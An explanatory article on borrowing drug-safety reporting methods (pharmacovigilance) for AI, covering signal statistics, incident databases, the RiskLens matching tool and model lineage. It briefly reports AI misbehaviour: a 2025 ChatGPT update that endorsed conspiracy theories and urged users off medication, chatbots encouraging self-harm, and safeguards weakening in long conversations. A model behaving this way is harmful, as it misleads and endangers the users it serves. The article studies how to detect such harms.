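Regulators learn about many of a drug's harms only after it goes on sale. The practice of collecting reports of these harms, investigating them and preventing them is called *pharmacovigilance*, and several groups of researchers now want something similar for AI. Such reports matter for prediction because an analyst can use one system's harms to predict another's only if somebody has recorded them.

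Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, explain why drug trials before approval can miss harms. These trials generally enrol no more than 3,000 people and tend to leave out the very young, the very old and people who have other illnesses or take other medicines. If a drug harms 1 patient in 10,000, there is about a 74% chance that no case will occur in a trial that gives it to 3,000 people.

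After approving a drug, regulators rely heavily on case reports. Patients, carers, health workers and manufacturers can all submit them, and manufacturers must submit some. A report gives the drug, the dose, the batch number, the patient's other medicines, what happened and how doctors treated it. Reports go to the FDA in the United States and to the EudraVigilance database in Europe.

The reports then need a common vocabulary. If one doctor writes "heart attack" and another writes "myocardial infarction", a computer will count two effects. Regulators avoid this with MedDRA, a standard dictionary of medical terms available in several languages.

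### The proportional reporting ratio

With a shared vocabulary, analysts can count the reports and look for signals. One common measure is the *proportional reporting ratio*, which the British medicines regulator uses, according to *Privacy preserving data anonymization of spontaneous ADE reporting system dataset*. It compares how large a share of a drug's reports name an effect with the same share for all other drugs. Here is an invented example:

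| | Reports naming the effect | Other reports | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| All other drugs | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{20/200}{100/10{,}000} = \frac{10\%}{1\%} = 10$$

*Real-World Data on Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions to Drugs* uses a typical set of conditions for a signal. There must be at least three reports, the ratio must be at least 2, and the lower end of its 95% confidence interval must be above 1. The chi-squared statistic, which measures how far the counts are from those expected by chance, must be at least 4. Drug X easily meets these conditions, with an interval from about 6.3 to 15.8 and a chi-squared statistic of about 137. The cut-offs are conventions, and *Therapeutic class-specific signal detection of bradycardia associated with propranolol hydrochloride* uses 3 for the ratio instead of 2.

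Both percentages are shares of reports, not of patients, so a ratio of 10 doesn't mean that X is ten times as dangerous as other drugs. The ratio would be the same whether the 200 reports came from 10,000 users or 10 million.

The ratio also depends on reports of other effects. If X caused less nausea, so that its other reports fell from 180 to 20, the effect would make up half of X's reports and the ratio would rise to 50, even though no more patients had been harmed. Under-reporting wouldn't change the ratio if doctors reported the same fraction of every effect for every drug, but they don't. For example, a news story about X may prompt them to report cases they otherwise wouldn't.

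### From a signal to a cause, and from a drug to its class

A signal is therefore a reason to investigate. Investigators check whether another medicine could explain the effect. They also look at what happened when the patient stopped taking the drug (*dechallenge*) and, in some cases, started again (*rechallenge*). If a rash clears up when the patient stops the drug and comes back when they restart it, that is good evidence that the drug caused it. Investigators grade the link as certain, probable, possible or unlikely, and have separate grades for reports with too little information.

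When a drug appears to cause a harm, regulators ask whether related drugs cause it too. They consider the evidence on each related drug and whether the drugs all act in the same way. If a class effect seems likely, they can put the warning on every drug in the class, even those with little evidence of their own. For example, Merck withdrew the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) in 2004 after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes. In 2005 the FDA asked the makers of other prescription painkillers in the same broad family, the NSAIDs, to add a prominent warning about this risk. Most of the older NSAIDs had never been through a long trial that could have detected it, but the FDA treated the missing data as a reason for caution and relied on the drugs' similarity.

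Analysts can also look for a class effect by changing the comparison group. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 other reports concern drugs in the same class as X, and 50 of those name the effect. X then has a ratio of 1 when compared with the rest of its class, because the share is 10% for both. But the whole class, including X, has 70 reports of the effect out of 700, against 50 out of 9,500 for all other drugs, which is a ratio of 19. A warning on X alone could lead patients to switch to other drugs with the same problem.

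### Algorithmovigilance

In 2021, Embi proposed the term *algorithmovigilance* for applying these ideas to health care algorithms. Balendran and colleagues adopted the term and set out five practices they think AI monitoring should borrow.

| Practice | For drugs | Proposed for medical AI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation after approval | Studies of larger and more varied groups of patients | Tests with data from later dates, other hospitals and other clinical settings, and studies of how people use the system |
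| Case reports | Drug, dose, reaction, other medicines | Software version, hardware, data processing, events leading up to the error |
| Common vocabulary | MedDRA and a standard report format | Shared terms for data, models and tests |
| Causal assessment | Stopping and restarting the drug | Reproducing the error and removing parts of the system |
| Informing users | Leaflets listing harms by seriousness and frequency | Similar documents for staff and patients, and a public database |

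The causal tests may be the easiest to borrow. The counterpart of rechallenge is a reproducibility test, in which engineers try to recreate the conditions of the error, then vary them to find related errors. They can often do this on a copy of the system, without exposing another patient. The counterpart of dechallenge is an *ablation study*, in which they remove one component at a time to find which one caused the error, such as the scanner, the software that prepares the image, or the way a doctor reads the output. Ablation is more precise than dechallenge because a doctor can only stop the whole drug.

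Language models make these tests harder because they can give different answers to the same question. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, studied a model that a San Diego hospital system used to check the records of patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The model answered each question about each patient several times, and its answers all agreed for 83.6% of the patient-question pairs. Because answers can vary like this, an error's absence from one rerun is weak evidence about its cause. Engineers need to run the system many times with and without the suspected component and compare how often the error occurs.

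### Finding the people a system harms most

Reports can also reveal which groups of users a system harms most. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to identify these groups while reports are still arriving. The method works on reports about a single system and requires knowing what share of the system's users belongs to each group.

Write $\mu_G^0$ for group $G$'s share of users and $\mu_G$ for its share of reports. The method tests whether

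$$\mu_G > \beta\,\mu_G^0$$

where the analyst chooses $\beta$. With $\beta = 2$, a group that makes up 10% of users has to send more than 20% of the reports.

A group might send more reports simply because its members are more willing to complain. To allow for this, the analyst assumes that the group's number of reports per case of harm is at most $b$ times the average for all users. If the group passes the test, its members suffer harm at least $\beta/b$ times as often as the average user. For example, with $\beta = 1.75$ and $b = 1.25$, the harm is at least 1.4 times as common in the group. The analyst can't estimate $b$ from the reports and has to guess it, so the conclusion depends on the accuracy of that guess.

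Checking the numbers after every report creates another problem, since it gives chance many opportunities to produce a false alarm. One of the researchers' solutions works like a series of bets. Each group starts with a stake of 1. After each report, the analyst multiplies the stake by

$$1+\lambda(1-\beta\mu_G^0)\ \text{ if the reporter is in } G, \qquad 1-\lambda\beta\mu_G^0\ \text{ if not,}$$

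where $\lambda$ is the size of the bet, which the method adjusts as it goes along. Take a group with 10% of users, and let $\beta = 2$ and $\lambda = 0.5$. A report from the group multiplies the stake by 1.4, and any other report multiplies it by 0.9. If the group sends exactly 20% of the reports, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1, so the stake isn't expected to grow. If it sends 60%, the average is 1.2 and the stake tends to grow quickly. With 29 groups and a 10% limit on the chance of any false alarm, the method flags a group when its stake reaches 29/0.1, or 290.

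Dai and colleagues tried this on American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They fed in the reports in the order they had arrived. With $\beta = 2$, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after only 61 reports and before published studies had identified young men as the most affected group. The test identified who was at risk, but the researchers already knew to look at myocarditis because doctors had noticed it in individual patients.

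Their other experiment used real mortgage decisions from 2019, with 115 groups of applicants. Nobody had collected complaints, so the researchers simulated them under three assumptions about who would report. The harm was being refused a loan despite a healthy level of debt. With $\beta = 1.2$, the betting test raised its first alarm after an average of 403 to 638 reports, depending on the assumption. The groups it flagged had suffered this harm at about 1.65 to 1.70 times the average rate. With $\beta = 1.8$, it needed roughly 4,600 to 16,400 reports.

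A faster test was less reliable. When applicants with worse finances were more likely to complain and $\beta$ was 1.6, the test correctly found groups that sent many reports, but the groups it flagged first had an average risk of harm only 1.05 times the normal one.

### Reporting systems and logs

These methods need reports about one particular system, which public collections rarely have. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) point out that existing AI incident databases mostly gather news events about any AI system. They propose letting people who use or are affected by a given system report problems to an administrator, who would combine the reports and act on the patterns. The administrator could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body.

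At present, developers sometimes learn of faults in AI systems through social media, which wasn't designed for reporting them. In April 2025 OpenAI changed the model behind ChatGPT, and users complained online that it now endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI reversed the change about a week later. Dai, Raji and colleagues suspect that the complaints worked partly because they made popular posts. A fault that affects few people, or is less interesting to share, could go unnoticed for much longer.

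They also stress that collecting complaints isn't enough. The American consumer finance regulator passes complaints on to banks, which have to answer them. As far as the researchers know, the patterns in those complaints have not led to further enforcement or new laws. The vaccine database exists to find patterns, and officials have used it to discover side effects.

Noori and colleagues propose MedLog, which records every use of a medical AI model, so its records can include failures that give nobody a reason to complain. Each record has nine fields, covering technical details, the model, the user, the patient or other subject, the inputs, the model's intermediate steps, the outputs, the outcome and any feedback. They tried MedLog in four places, including an intensive care unit in Bern where a model warns of organ failure.

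The Bern log revealed a fault that staff could not see. Among patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours, the model's average risk score was 0.18 when their last laboratory result was less than two hours old, but 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. The model had apparently learned that doctors order fewer tests for patients who seem well, so it treated an old result as a sign of lower risk. A low score would have reassured doctors, so they would have had nothing to report.

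A log also records how often people use a system, which case reports can't. In New York, MedLog recorded 2.9 million predictions for 791,319 patients from a model that estimates who will miss an appointment. The drawbacks are cost and the risk to privacy, since the records can contain a great deal about patients and staff.

In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommend requiring developers to report harms and letting users report them voluntarily. They would start with a short list of well-defined harms, because a vague list produces many useless reports. They concede that people sometimes fail to file even compulsory reports, such as those on vaccine reactions. They suggest legal protection as one incentive to report.

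### What the law requires in late 2026

Few of these proposals have become law. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The Act also has a reporting duty for "high-risk" systems, but an amendment has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026). The reporting duty for those systems will probably have little practical effect before those dates.

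California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies only to a few developers of the most advanced models, and covers only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. New York's RAISE Act, which is similarly narrow, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reporting as of May 2026, though general rules on medical devices or vehicles can apply to products that contain AI.

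The European and Californian laws don't require officials to publish the reports. Outside analysts assessing a new system will therefore still learn what went wrong with similar ones mainly from news stories, lawsuits and whatever companies choose to disclose.

### How AI systems differ from drugs

A drug sold today contains the same molecule as it did ten years ago, so analysts can pool reports from both periods. An AI system can change every few weeks and keep its name. Suppose users send 200 reports about a chatbot, and 20 of them mention dangerous advice. All 20 are among the 50 reports sent during one week when a faulty version was running. Dangerous advice then appears in 10% of the pooled reports, but in 40% of those about the faulty version and none of those about other versions.

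Balendran and colleagues propose to deal with this by including the AI system's version in each report, and MedLog records it automatically. They also note that AI systems are easier to update than drugs. A developer who finds the fault may be able to correct it for every user.

Doctors can also measure a drug's dose in milligrams and check whether harm increases with it, but AI has no obvious equivalent. The number of messages could serve as a measure, especially as some chatbots' safeguards weaken in long conversations, but exposure also depends on whether those messages are about a spreadsheet or suicide.

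People outside the companies also don't usually know how many people have been exposed to an AI system. Prescriptions and sales give at least a rough count of a drug's users, but AI developers seldom publish anything comparable. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 transparency index on which developers scored an average of only 15% for disclosing how people use their models and with what effects.

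Mengesha and colleagues estimated how often chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when Americans raised the subject in conversation. They also searched the AI Incident Database for matching entries.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the database | 2 | 12 |
| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated harmful responses | 2.4 million | 4 million |
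| Harmful responses per conversation | 60% | 33% |

The database entries rose sixfold, while the estimated risk per conversation fell by almost half. Total harm still grew because use increased faster than the risk fell. The estimates are rough because they assume that other chatbots and their users resemble ChatGPT and its users. In the researchers' model, the conclusion that use was rising while the risk per conversation fell had a weight of 59%, and drawing no conclusion had a weight of 32%.

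The setting also matters more for AI than for most drugs. A drug's effects vary mainly with the patient, while Balendran and colleagues note that an AI system's performance also depends on the software around it and on how staff work. With the Bern model, for example, a hospital that tests every patient every two hours might never encounter the fault, while one that tests once a day could encounter it constantly. A report that names only the model would leave out how often each hospital tests.

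While regulators approve a drug for particular conditions, even if doctors sometimes prescribe it for others, people use a general chatbot for homework, programming, legal questions and grief. This range of uses distorts the proportional reporting ratio. A chatbot popular with programmers will get many complaints about bad code, so complaints about self-harm will be a small share of its reports even if it handles conversations about self-harm badly.

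Supporters of the analogy can answer that drugs also involve unknowns. Balendran and colleagues point out that scientists don't fully understand how some widely used drugs work, yet pharmacovigilance is still effective for them. Patients also take drugs in combinations that no trial has tested. This answer is convincing for detecting harms. People can record that a chatbot gave dangerous advice, describe the event in standard terms, and test whether the advice recurs without needing to understand how the chatbot works. AI safety reporting can adopt these methods now, although it still needs its own equivalent of MedDRA and far better counts of how often systems are used.

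Prediction also needs a standard description of the system itself. Chemists can describe compounds with molecular fingerprints, but two analysts describing a chatbot may choose different features and get different neighbours. Developers publish *model cards*, documents that describe a model's design, intended use and known limits, and MedLog records link to them. But these links don't give analysts a list of comparable features, and a version number only identifies the system.

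The same gap hinders class warnings. If regulators confirmed that one health chatbot gives dangerous dosing advice, they would have to decide which other products to warn about. The class might be every product built on the same model, every chatbot that answers health questions, or every system missing the same safeguard. For NSAIDs, the FDA could start from a drug class that pharmacologists had already defined.

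## RiskLens: matching new products to past incidents

RiskLens compares a new AI product with past incidents from a public database using a fixed list of features, much as chemists compare molecules by their fingerprints. Tang and colleagues designed it for teams that are still developing a product and want to know which past failures it might repeat. Before RiskLens, people searched such databases by hand or with text-matching software.

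### The incident databases

McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, introduced the AI Incident Database to answer the question "what can go wrong when someone deploys this system". He modelled it on the aviation industry's accident records and on a public register of software security flaws. One of his examples is already a case of prediction from similarity, with a single keyword as the only feature. A social network is about to launch automatic translation, and its risk officer searches the database for "translate". The search returns 40 reports, some about a user whom police arrested because software had translated his "good morning" as "attack them". The officer learns that nobody can fully prevent such errors, but that labelling machine translations clearly reduces the risk.

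By 2024 the AI Incident Database held over 750 incidents, supported by more than 3,000 reports, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). RiskLens uses its main counterpart, the AIAAIC repository. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that the AI Incident Database's focus on avoiding implementation failures encourages people to look for technical causes. As a result, an analyst may match systems by their technology when the incident was caused by how people used them.

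The rules for what counts as an incident also affect what anyone can predict. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) tell editors to exclude an event if the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Editors record allegations without deciding whether they are true.

A near miss generally counts as an incident only if something outside the system prevented the harm. A robot behaving dangerously until a worker cuts the power would count, but usually not one detecting its own abnormal movement and shutting down. This makes sense for a record of harms, but it leaves out evidence about what safeguards prevent. A developer who copied the second robot without its shutdown mechanism might find no recorded incident that shows the danger.

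### Variants

The AI Incident Database has its own test of whether two incidents are alike. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* introduced the *variant* because editors could not write a separate entry for each of thousands of nearly identical events. In the paper's example, if a facial recognition system at Palestinian checkpoints repeatedly misidentified people, each later mistake would be a variant of the first.

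Atherton and McGregor currently define a variant as a distinct incident that involves the same system as a known one and has substantially similar causes and harms. Being about the same topic isn't enough. In a blog post on the change, the database's editors said they wanted to use variants to collect large sets of inputs that had led to harm, which developers could use in safety tests.

This definition requires similar causes, so it is closer to Hesse's rule for analogies than a similarity score is. But it also requires the same system and a harm that has already happened, so an analyst can't use it to predict the harms of a new product. Tang and colleagues study a looser relation, which they call *incident transferability*. An incident is transferable if a failure in one setting is useful evidence about risks in another, and the analyst has to explain why.

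### Matching by text

Software can compare two texts by turning each into an *embedding*, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. In *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025) used embeddings to match news reports to the incidents they describe. The right incident was among the top three suggestions for 98.2% of the test reports.

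That figure is high partly because the task is easy. Two reports about the Amazon warehouse robot that punctured a can of bear repellent, for example, mention the same company, the same place and the same unusual object. A new product shares no such details with a past incident involving another company's product. Russo and colleagues warn that text similarity may miss the causal mechanism.

*Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) applied text similarity to products that people were still designing. The tool works alongside the software in which a person writes a prompt, the instructions that turn a general language model into, say, a translator or a tutor. It compares the prompt's embedding with the embeddings of more than 3,000 reports in the AI Incident Database. Two similarity cut-offs, 0.69 and 0.75, sort the reports into irrelevant, remotely relevant and moderately relevant.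 The user sees up to 30 headlines and a warning symbol that shows how many reports matched.

The researchers use that number as a rough measure of the prompt's risk. But the number must also depend on how much journalists have written about the subject, so a prompt on a widely covered topic could trigger a stronger warning than a more dangerous prompt on a topic that gets little coverage.

Farsight also displays possible uses and harms that a language model has generated. To test whether Farsight helped, the researchers recruited 42 people at Google who had experience writing prompts. Each person listed the possible harms of an email summariser without help, used one of three tools on a different task, and then listed the harms of an article summariser, again without help.

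| Tool used in between | Average change in harms listed |
|---|---|
| Farsight | +2.42 |
| Farsight Lite, with fewer interactive features | +3.00 |
| Existing written guidance | −0.14 |

People who had used either version of Farsight thought of more harms afterwards, even without the tool. Seven raters scored the harms for likelihood and severity, and the average scores didn't change significantly. But the raters hardly agreed with each other. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree, was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. The ratings are therefore weak evidence about whether the extra harms were worth listing.

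The study also can't show that past incidents caused the improvement, because participants saw the generated harms too. They rated the incident panel lower than Farsight's other features, and some said the incidents weren't very relevant to their prompts. The researchers describe a similar problem in an invented scenario where a teacher is building a tool to give feedback on essays. Farsight mostly finds articles about students using AI to cheat. The articles and the prompt are both about AI in education, but a tool that helps a teacher mark essays doesn't cause cheating.

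### How RiskLens scores a match

RiskLens uses explicit features in addition to the text. Tang and colleagues took the products from Product Hunt, a website where developers announce new products, and divided their data into two periods.

| | May 2023 to October 2024 | November 2024 to June 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 9,688 | 755 | 10,443 |
| Incidents | 346 | 1,688 | 2,034 |

The original model was built on data from the earlier period. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, read the description of each product and incident and had to choose exactly one value for each of eight features, even for a product with several uses.

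The model gives each pair of product and incident a relevance score:

$$\hat y = \sigma\left(\sum_{i=1}^{8}\beta_i m_i + \beta_{\text{text}}\,\text{sim}_{\text{text}} + b\right), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $m_i$ is 1 if the product and the incident have the same value for feature $i$ and 0 if they don't, and $\beta_i$ is the weight of that feature. The term $\text{sim}_{\text{text}}$ is the similarity of the two descriptions' embeddings, and $b$ is a constant. The function $\sigma$ turns the total into a score between 0 and 1.

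To get training examples of relevant and irrelevant pairs, the researchers sampled 50,000 of the roughly 3.35 million possible pairs and had GPT-4o rate each from 1 to 5 on six criteria: logical coherence, factual accuracy, contextual relevance, application domain match, practical implementability and exploitability. They averaged the six ratings and rescaled the average to a 0–1 range, so an average of 4 became 0.75. They then adjusted the weights to bring the model's scores as close as possible to the rescaled ratings.

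| Feature | Example values | Weight | A match multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology type | language model, computer vision | 1.178 | 3.2 |
| Application domain | healthcare, finance | 1.058 | 2.9 |
| Scale of operation | individual, enterprise | 0.940 | 2.6 |
| Deployment setting | web app, mobile app | 0.859 | 2.4 |
| Output type | generation, classification | 0.762 | 2.1 |
| Target user group | professionals, general public | 0.650 | 1.9 |
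| Model class | transformer, CNN | 0.632 | 1.9 |
| Interaction modality | text, voice | 0.489 | 1.6 |

The last column uses odds because a match has the same effect on the odds whatever the other features are. The odds form of a score is the score divided by one minus the score. Suppose a product and an incident differ in technology type and application domain, and their score is 0.10. The odds are 0.10/0.90, or about 0.11. If both features matched and nothing else changed, the odds would be multiplied by

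$$e^{1.178+1.058} = e^{2.236} \approx 9.4$$

The odds would rise to about 1.04, which corresponds to a score of 0.51.

A score of 0.51 estimates how relevant GPT-4o would rate the incident, not the chance that the product will cause the harm. An incident could be highly relevant to a thousand health chatbots even if it never happens again in any of them.

The weights have the same limitation, since they describe GPT-4o's ratings and not the causes of harm. Application domain has the second-largest weight, at least partly because one of the six rating criteria the researchers gave GPT-4o was how well the application domains matched.

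When someone enters a new product, GPT-4o fills in its eight features and the model ranks every incident in the collection. RiskLens shows the top five, with the features that matched. A language model then writes scenarios of how something similar could happen with the product and suggests ways to prevent it. New incidents are added to the collection every month without retraining.

### Good and bad matches

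Tang and colleagues tested RiskLens's ranking on 50 products that the model hadn't seen in training. The competing method ranked incidents only by how similar their descriptions were to the product's. They compared the two top-five lists position by position, which gave 250 pairs of incidents, and dropped four pairs in which both methods had chosen the same incident. GPT-4o then judged which incident in each remaining pair was more relevant to the product's risks, without being told which method had chosen which. It picked RiskLens's incident in 212 of the 246 pairs (86.2%).

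| Product | RiskLens's choice | Text similarity's choice | Preferred by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selzy, an email marketing tool | Researchers used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails | Amazon's Alexa suggested a dangerous physical challenge | RiskLens |
| Fryda, a digital wallet | Character AI users could see other people's conversations and account details | Adobe trained its Firefly image generator on competitors' AI-generated images | RiskLens |
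| Out Of The Blue, a business intelligence platform | ChatGPT collected conversations for training without explicit consent | naviHealth used AI to deny insurance cover for care | Text similarity |

The match for Selzy is a good one, because the same ability that helps people write persuasive marketing emails might also help them write persuasive fraudulent ones. At least one alternative incident was a much weaker match, since a voice assistant suggesting a dangerous challenge has almost nothing to do with email.

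Fryda's match is less convincing. GPT-4o chose it because a wallet holds sensitive information, so a leak would be serious. That justifies concern about leaks in general, but it isn't evidence that Fryda has whatever fault exposed the Character AI accounts.

For Out Of The Blue, GPT-4o chose the insurance case because both systems are involved in automated decisions with important consequences. Many business products fit that description. Choosing the better of two incidents also doesn't show that either is useful.

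### Newer products and more features

The researchers then applied the model, without retraining it, to 150 products from the later period. They compared only each method's top suggestion, and GPT-4o preferred RiskLens's for 128 products, or 85.3%. The figure for the earlier products was 85.7%, so the advantage barely changed over 20 months, although the products had changed a good deal. GPT-4o had classed 1% of the earlier products as autonomous agents, compared with 18% of the later ones. So the eight features at least remained usable for newer kinds of product.

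To learn what the features left out, Tang and colleagues watched 21 people use RiskLens. All had experience with AI, and most were graduate students and researchers. The participants wanted to know whether a failure had affected vulnerable groups, which country's laws applied, what safeguards existed and how the system handled personal data. After using RiskLens, they rated their own plans for assessing risk higher on all 11 measures. The study had no control group, so the researchers couldn't tell whether RiskLens had raised the ratings or whether two hours of thinking about risk would have had the same effect.

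The researchers turned the participants' comments into 13 further features and retrained the model. In a new comparison with text similarity, the expanded version won 224 of 245 pairs, or 91.4%.

Deployment setting received the largest weight, 0.839. Two of the new features, failure mechanism and existing safeguards, sound closer to the causes of harm but received lower weights, 0.356 and 0.206.

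Such features are also hard to use for a new product. An incident record may describe what failed and whom it hurt, but a newly announced product has no failures to describe. GPT-4o has to infer the product's likely failure mechanism and categories of harm from the developer's own description, even though the comparison with past incidents was supposed to reveal them.

### What the win rates measure

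The researchers added the 13 features and changed the judging criteria at the same time, so the rise from 86.2% to 91.4% can't be attributed to the features alone. The revised instructions told GPT-4o to consider matters such as jurisdiction and affected groups, which the expanded model had just begun to match. The researchers did not test the original model under the new criteria, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from better suggestions.

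A bigger problem is that GPT-4o assigned the features, supplied the ratings used in training and judged the results. RiskLens was trained on 40,000 examples to reproduce GPT-4o's ratings, and the text-similarity method was not. So RiskLens would have had an advantage in this evaluation even if GPT-4o's ratings had been a poor measure of relevance.

Tang and colleagues checked GPT-4o against human judgement. One of them judged 50 pairs using the same criteria, and another verified the judgements. They agreed with GPT-4o on 43 pairs, a kappa of 0.71, which is much better than the agreement between the Farsight raters.

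This check supports RiskLens. Even if the 14% disagreement rate held for all 246 pairs, and GPT-4o had wrongly preferred RiskLens in every disagreement, RiskLens would still have won about 72% of the comparisons. But 50 pairs is a small sample, and the people who judged them had built the system. Outside experts might judge the relevance of an incident differently.

The model's accuracy on held-out pairs needs similar caution. Tang and colleagues set aside 10,000 of the 50,000 rated pairs, and on these the model's scores differed from GPT-4o's ratings by an average of 0.073, or about 0.3 points on the original five-point scale. But they split the pairs at random, so the same product or incident could appear in both the training and test sets. With only 346 incidents, each one appeared in about 116 training pairs on average. The model was therefore mostly scoring new combinations of incidents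 already in its training data, which is close to the easier test of restoring hidden cells in a finished table.

The overlap may matter most for text similarity, because training also adjusted how the model compares descriptions. Leaving out the text almost doubled the model's squared error, from 0.0177 to 0.0336. Some of that difference could arise because the model learned the wording of particular incidents. A fairer split would keep some products and incidents out of the training data entirely.

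### A test against later harm

None of these tests checked whether the harms suggested by RiskLens later happened. Even in the test on newer products, GPT-4o only judged which of two past incidents seemed more relevant. That test held out later products but not later harms, which is necessary for testing harm prediction.

Such a test would begin with a cut-off date, for example the end of October 2024. The researchers would give RiskLens only the incidents known by then and descriptions of systems as they were at launch. For each system, they would record the harms and causes suggested by its five top-ranked incidents. Later they would look for new incidents involving those systems, and people who hadn't seen the predictions would decide whether the harms and causes matched.

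The results would need to include two figures, as in the FDA study of drug labels: the share of later harms that RiskLens predicted and the share of its predictions that came true. They would also need a comparison with a method that ignores similarity, such as predicting the most common kinds of harm for every system. If a quarter of all incidents involve fraud, a list that always includes fraud will often match what happened.

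Choosing the systems would be difficult because most products on Product Hunt are too obscure to attract a reporter. Many of their harms would go unreported, and correct predictions would look like false alarms. The researchers could more easily start from the 1,688 incidents in the later period, after checking that each happened after the cut-off. They could identify the system involved in each one, rank the 346 earlier incidents for it, and count how often the top five included one with the same harm and cause. Drawing five earlier incidents at random would show how often this happens by chance.

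Working backwards would test only systems that already had an incident. To measure false alarms, the researchers would have to add systems that received similar press coverage but had no recorded incident. They would also need a language model whose training data ended before the cut-off date, because later data might include news of the harms the model was supposed to predict.

*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which draws on 1,901 AI incidents, pairs an incident with the company filing in force on the day it happened and labels both by type of risk. Readers can then see whether the company had already disclosed that kind of risk. RiskLens's predictions could be dated and stored in the same way, so that nobody could reinterpret them after an incident.

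### From similarity to causes

Despite the win rates, Tang and colleagues claim only that similarity is a starting point for judging whether an incident applies to a new product. The user still has to ask what made the original failure possible, whether those conditions are present in the new product, and what would prevent the same outcome. An incident from a different industry may turn out to apply even when one involving nearly the same technology does not.

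One participant said, for example, that an incident in which a company used personal data without permission may not apply to a company that has obtained informed consent. On Bartha's account, a critical difference of this kind defeats an analogy.

No single difference can be decisive in this way in RiskLens's formula. A mismatch adds nothing to the score, and enough matches elsewhere will make up for it. Like other similarity measures, the expanded model also gives a slightly lower score to a product that lacks the original system's safeguards, when the score should be higher. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that recording whether a safeguard exists doesn't show whether it would stop a particular failure.

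They suggest that future versions point out important differences as well as matches, and ask users whether the incident still applies despite those differences. They also argue that a rejected suggestion can still be useful. A team that dismisses an incident because its product has a particular safeguard learns that the product depends on that safeguard.

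## Failures shared by related AI models

RiskLens's original eight features record that a product uses a language model, but not which one. They wouldn't show that two health chatbots run on the same model, or that one runs on a slightly altered copy of the other's. Developers often start from a *base model*, already trained on a very large collection of text, and *fine-tune* it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. If faults pass from a model to the models made from it, a model's *lineage*, the models and data it came from, is a feature worth recording.

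Models without a common ancestor can also fail in similar ways. An alteration too small for a person to notice can fool an image classifier, a program that names what a picture shows. The altered picture often fools other classifiers too, even those with a different design and separately collected training pictures. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) attributes this to faint patterns in pictures that help distinguish kinds of objects but that a small alteration can change. Classifiers that learn from the same kinds of pictures tend to rely on the same faint patterns, so one alteration can mislead many of them. Language models can also share weaknesses in their safeguards, but the title of *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) suggests that identical training doesn't guarantee identical weaknesses.

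An analyst who predicts a model's failures from those of related models needs to know how often unrelated models fail in the same way. If they usually do, a closely related model's failure is hardly better evidence than an unrelated model's.

### A family tree from outputs

Many developers don't disclose which models theirs were derived from. *PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) infers this ancestry from the text that models generate, using a method from genetics. Geneticists compare two populations by how often each variant of a gene occurs in them. PhyloLM treats the beginning of a text as the gene and a model's continuation as the variant.

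The program gives each model 128 text openings, taken from either mathematics or programming, and collects 32 continuations of each. It keeps only the first four characters, because models divide words into pieces differently. Write $P_1(a|g)$ for the share of model 1's continuations of opening $g$ that begin with $a$. The similarity of two models is

$$S = \frac{\sum_g\sum_a P_1(a|g)\,P_2(a|g)}{\sqrt{\sum_g\sum_a P_1(a|g)^2\;\sum_g\sum_a P_2(a|g)^2}}$$

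Suppose there is only one opening, which model 1 continues with "like" 80% of the time and "want" 20%, while model 2 uses each half the time. Their similarity is $0.5/\sqrt{0.68 \times 0.5}$, or about 0.86. It would be 1 if the shares were identical and 0 if the models never gave the same continuation. The program converts similarities into distances with $D = -\log S$ and draws a tree in which models separated by short distances are on nearby branches.

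The tree, which shows which models behave alike, had the same branches for five descendants of Mistral 7B as the history their developers had published. It also placed most of the 111 open and 45 closed models with their own families. But it mixed together OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models, which come from different developers but had each learned from a version of Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages. Models can therefore be close together on the tree because of similar training data as well as shared ancestry.

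Yax and colleagues then used the similarities to predict scores on six *benchmarks*, or fixed sets of test questions. They removed one family of models at a time, fitted a formula to the others, and predicted the missing family's scores. Predicted and actual scores had an average correlation of 0.68, and the predictions accounted for about 48% of the variation. This is a harder test than RiskLens's random split because the formula was fitted without any models from the family it was tested on. For the same reason, the predictions depended mostly on resemblance between families, not on close ancestry.

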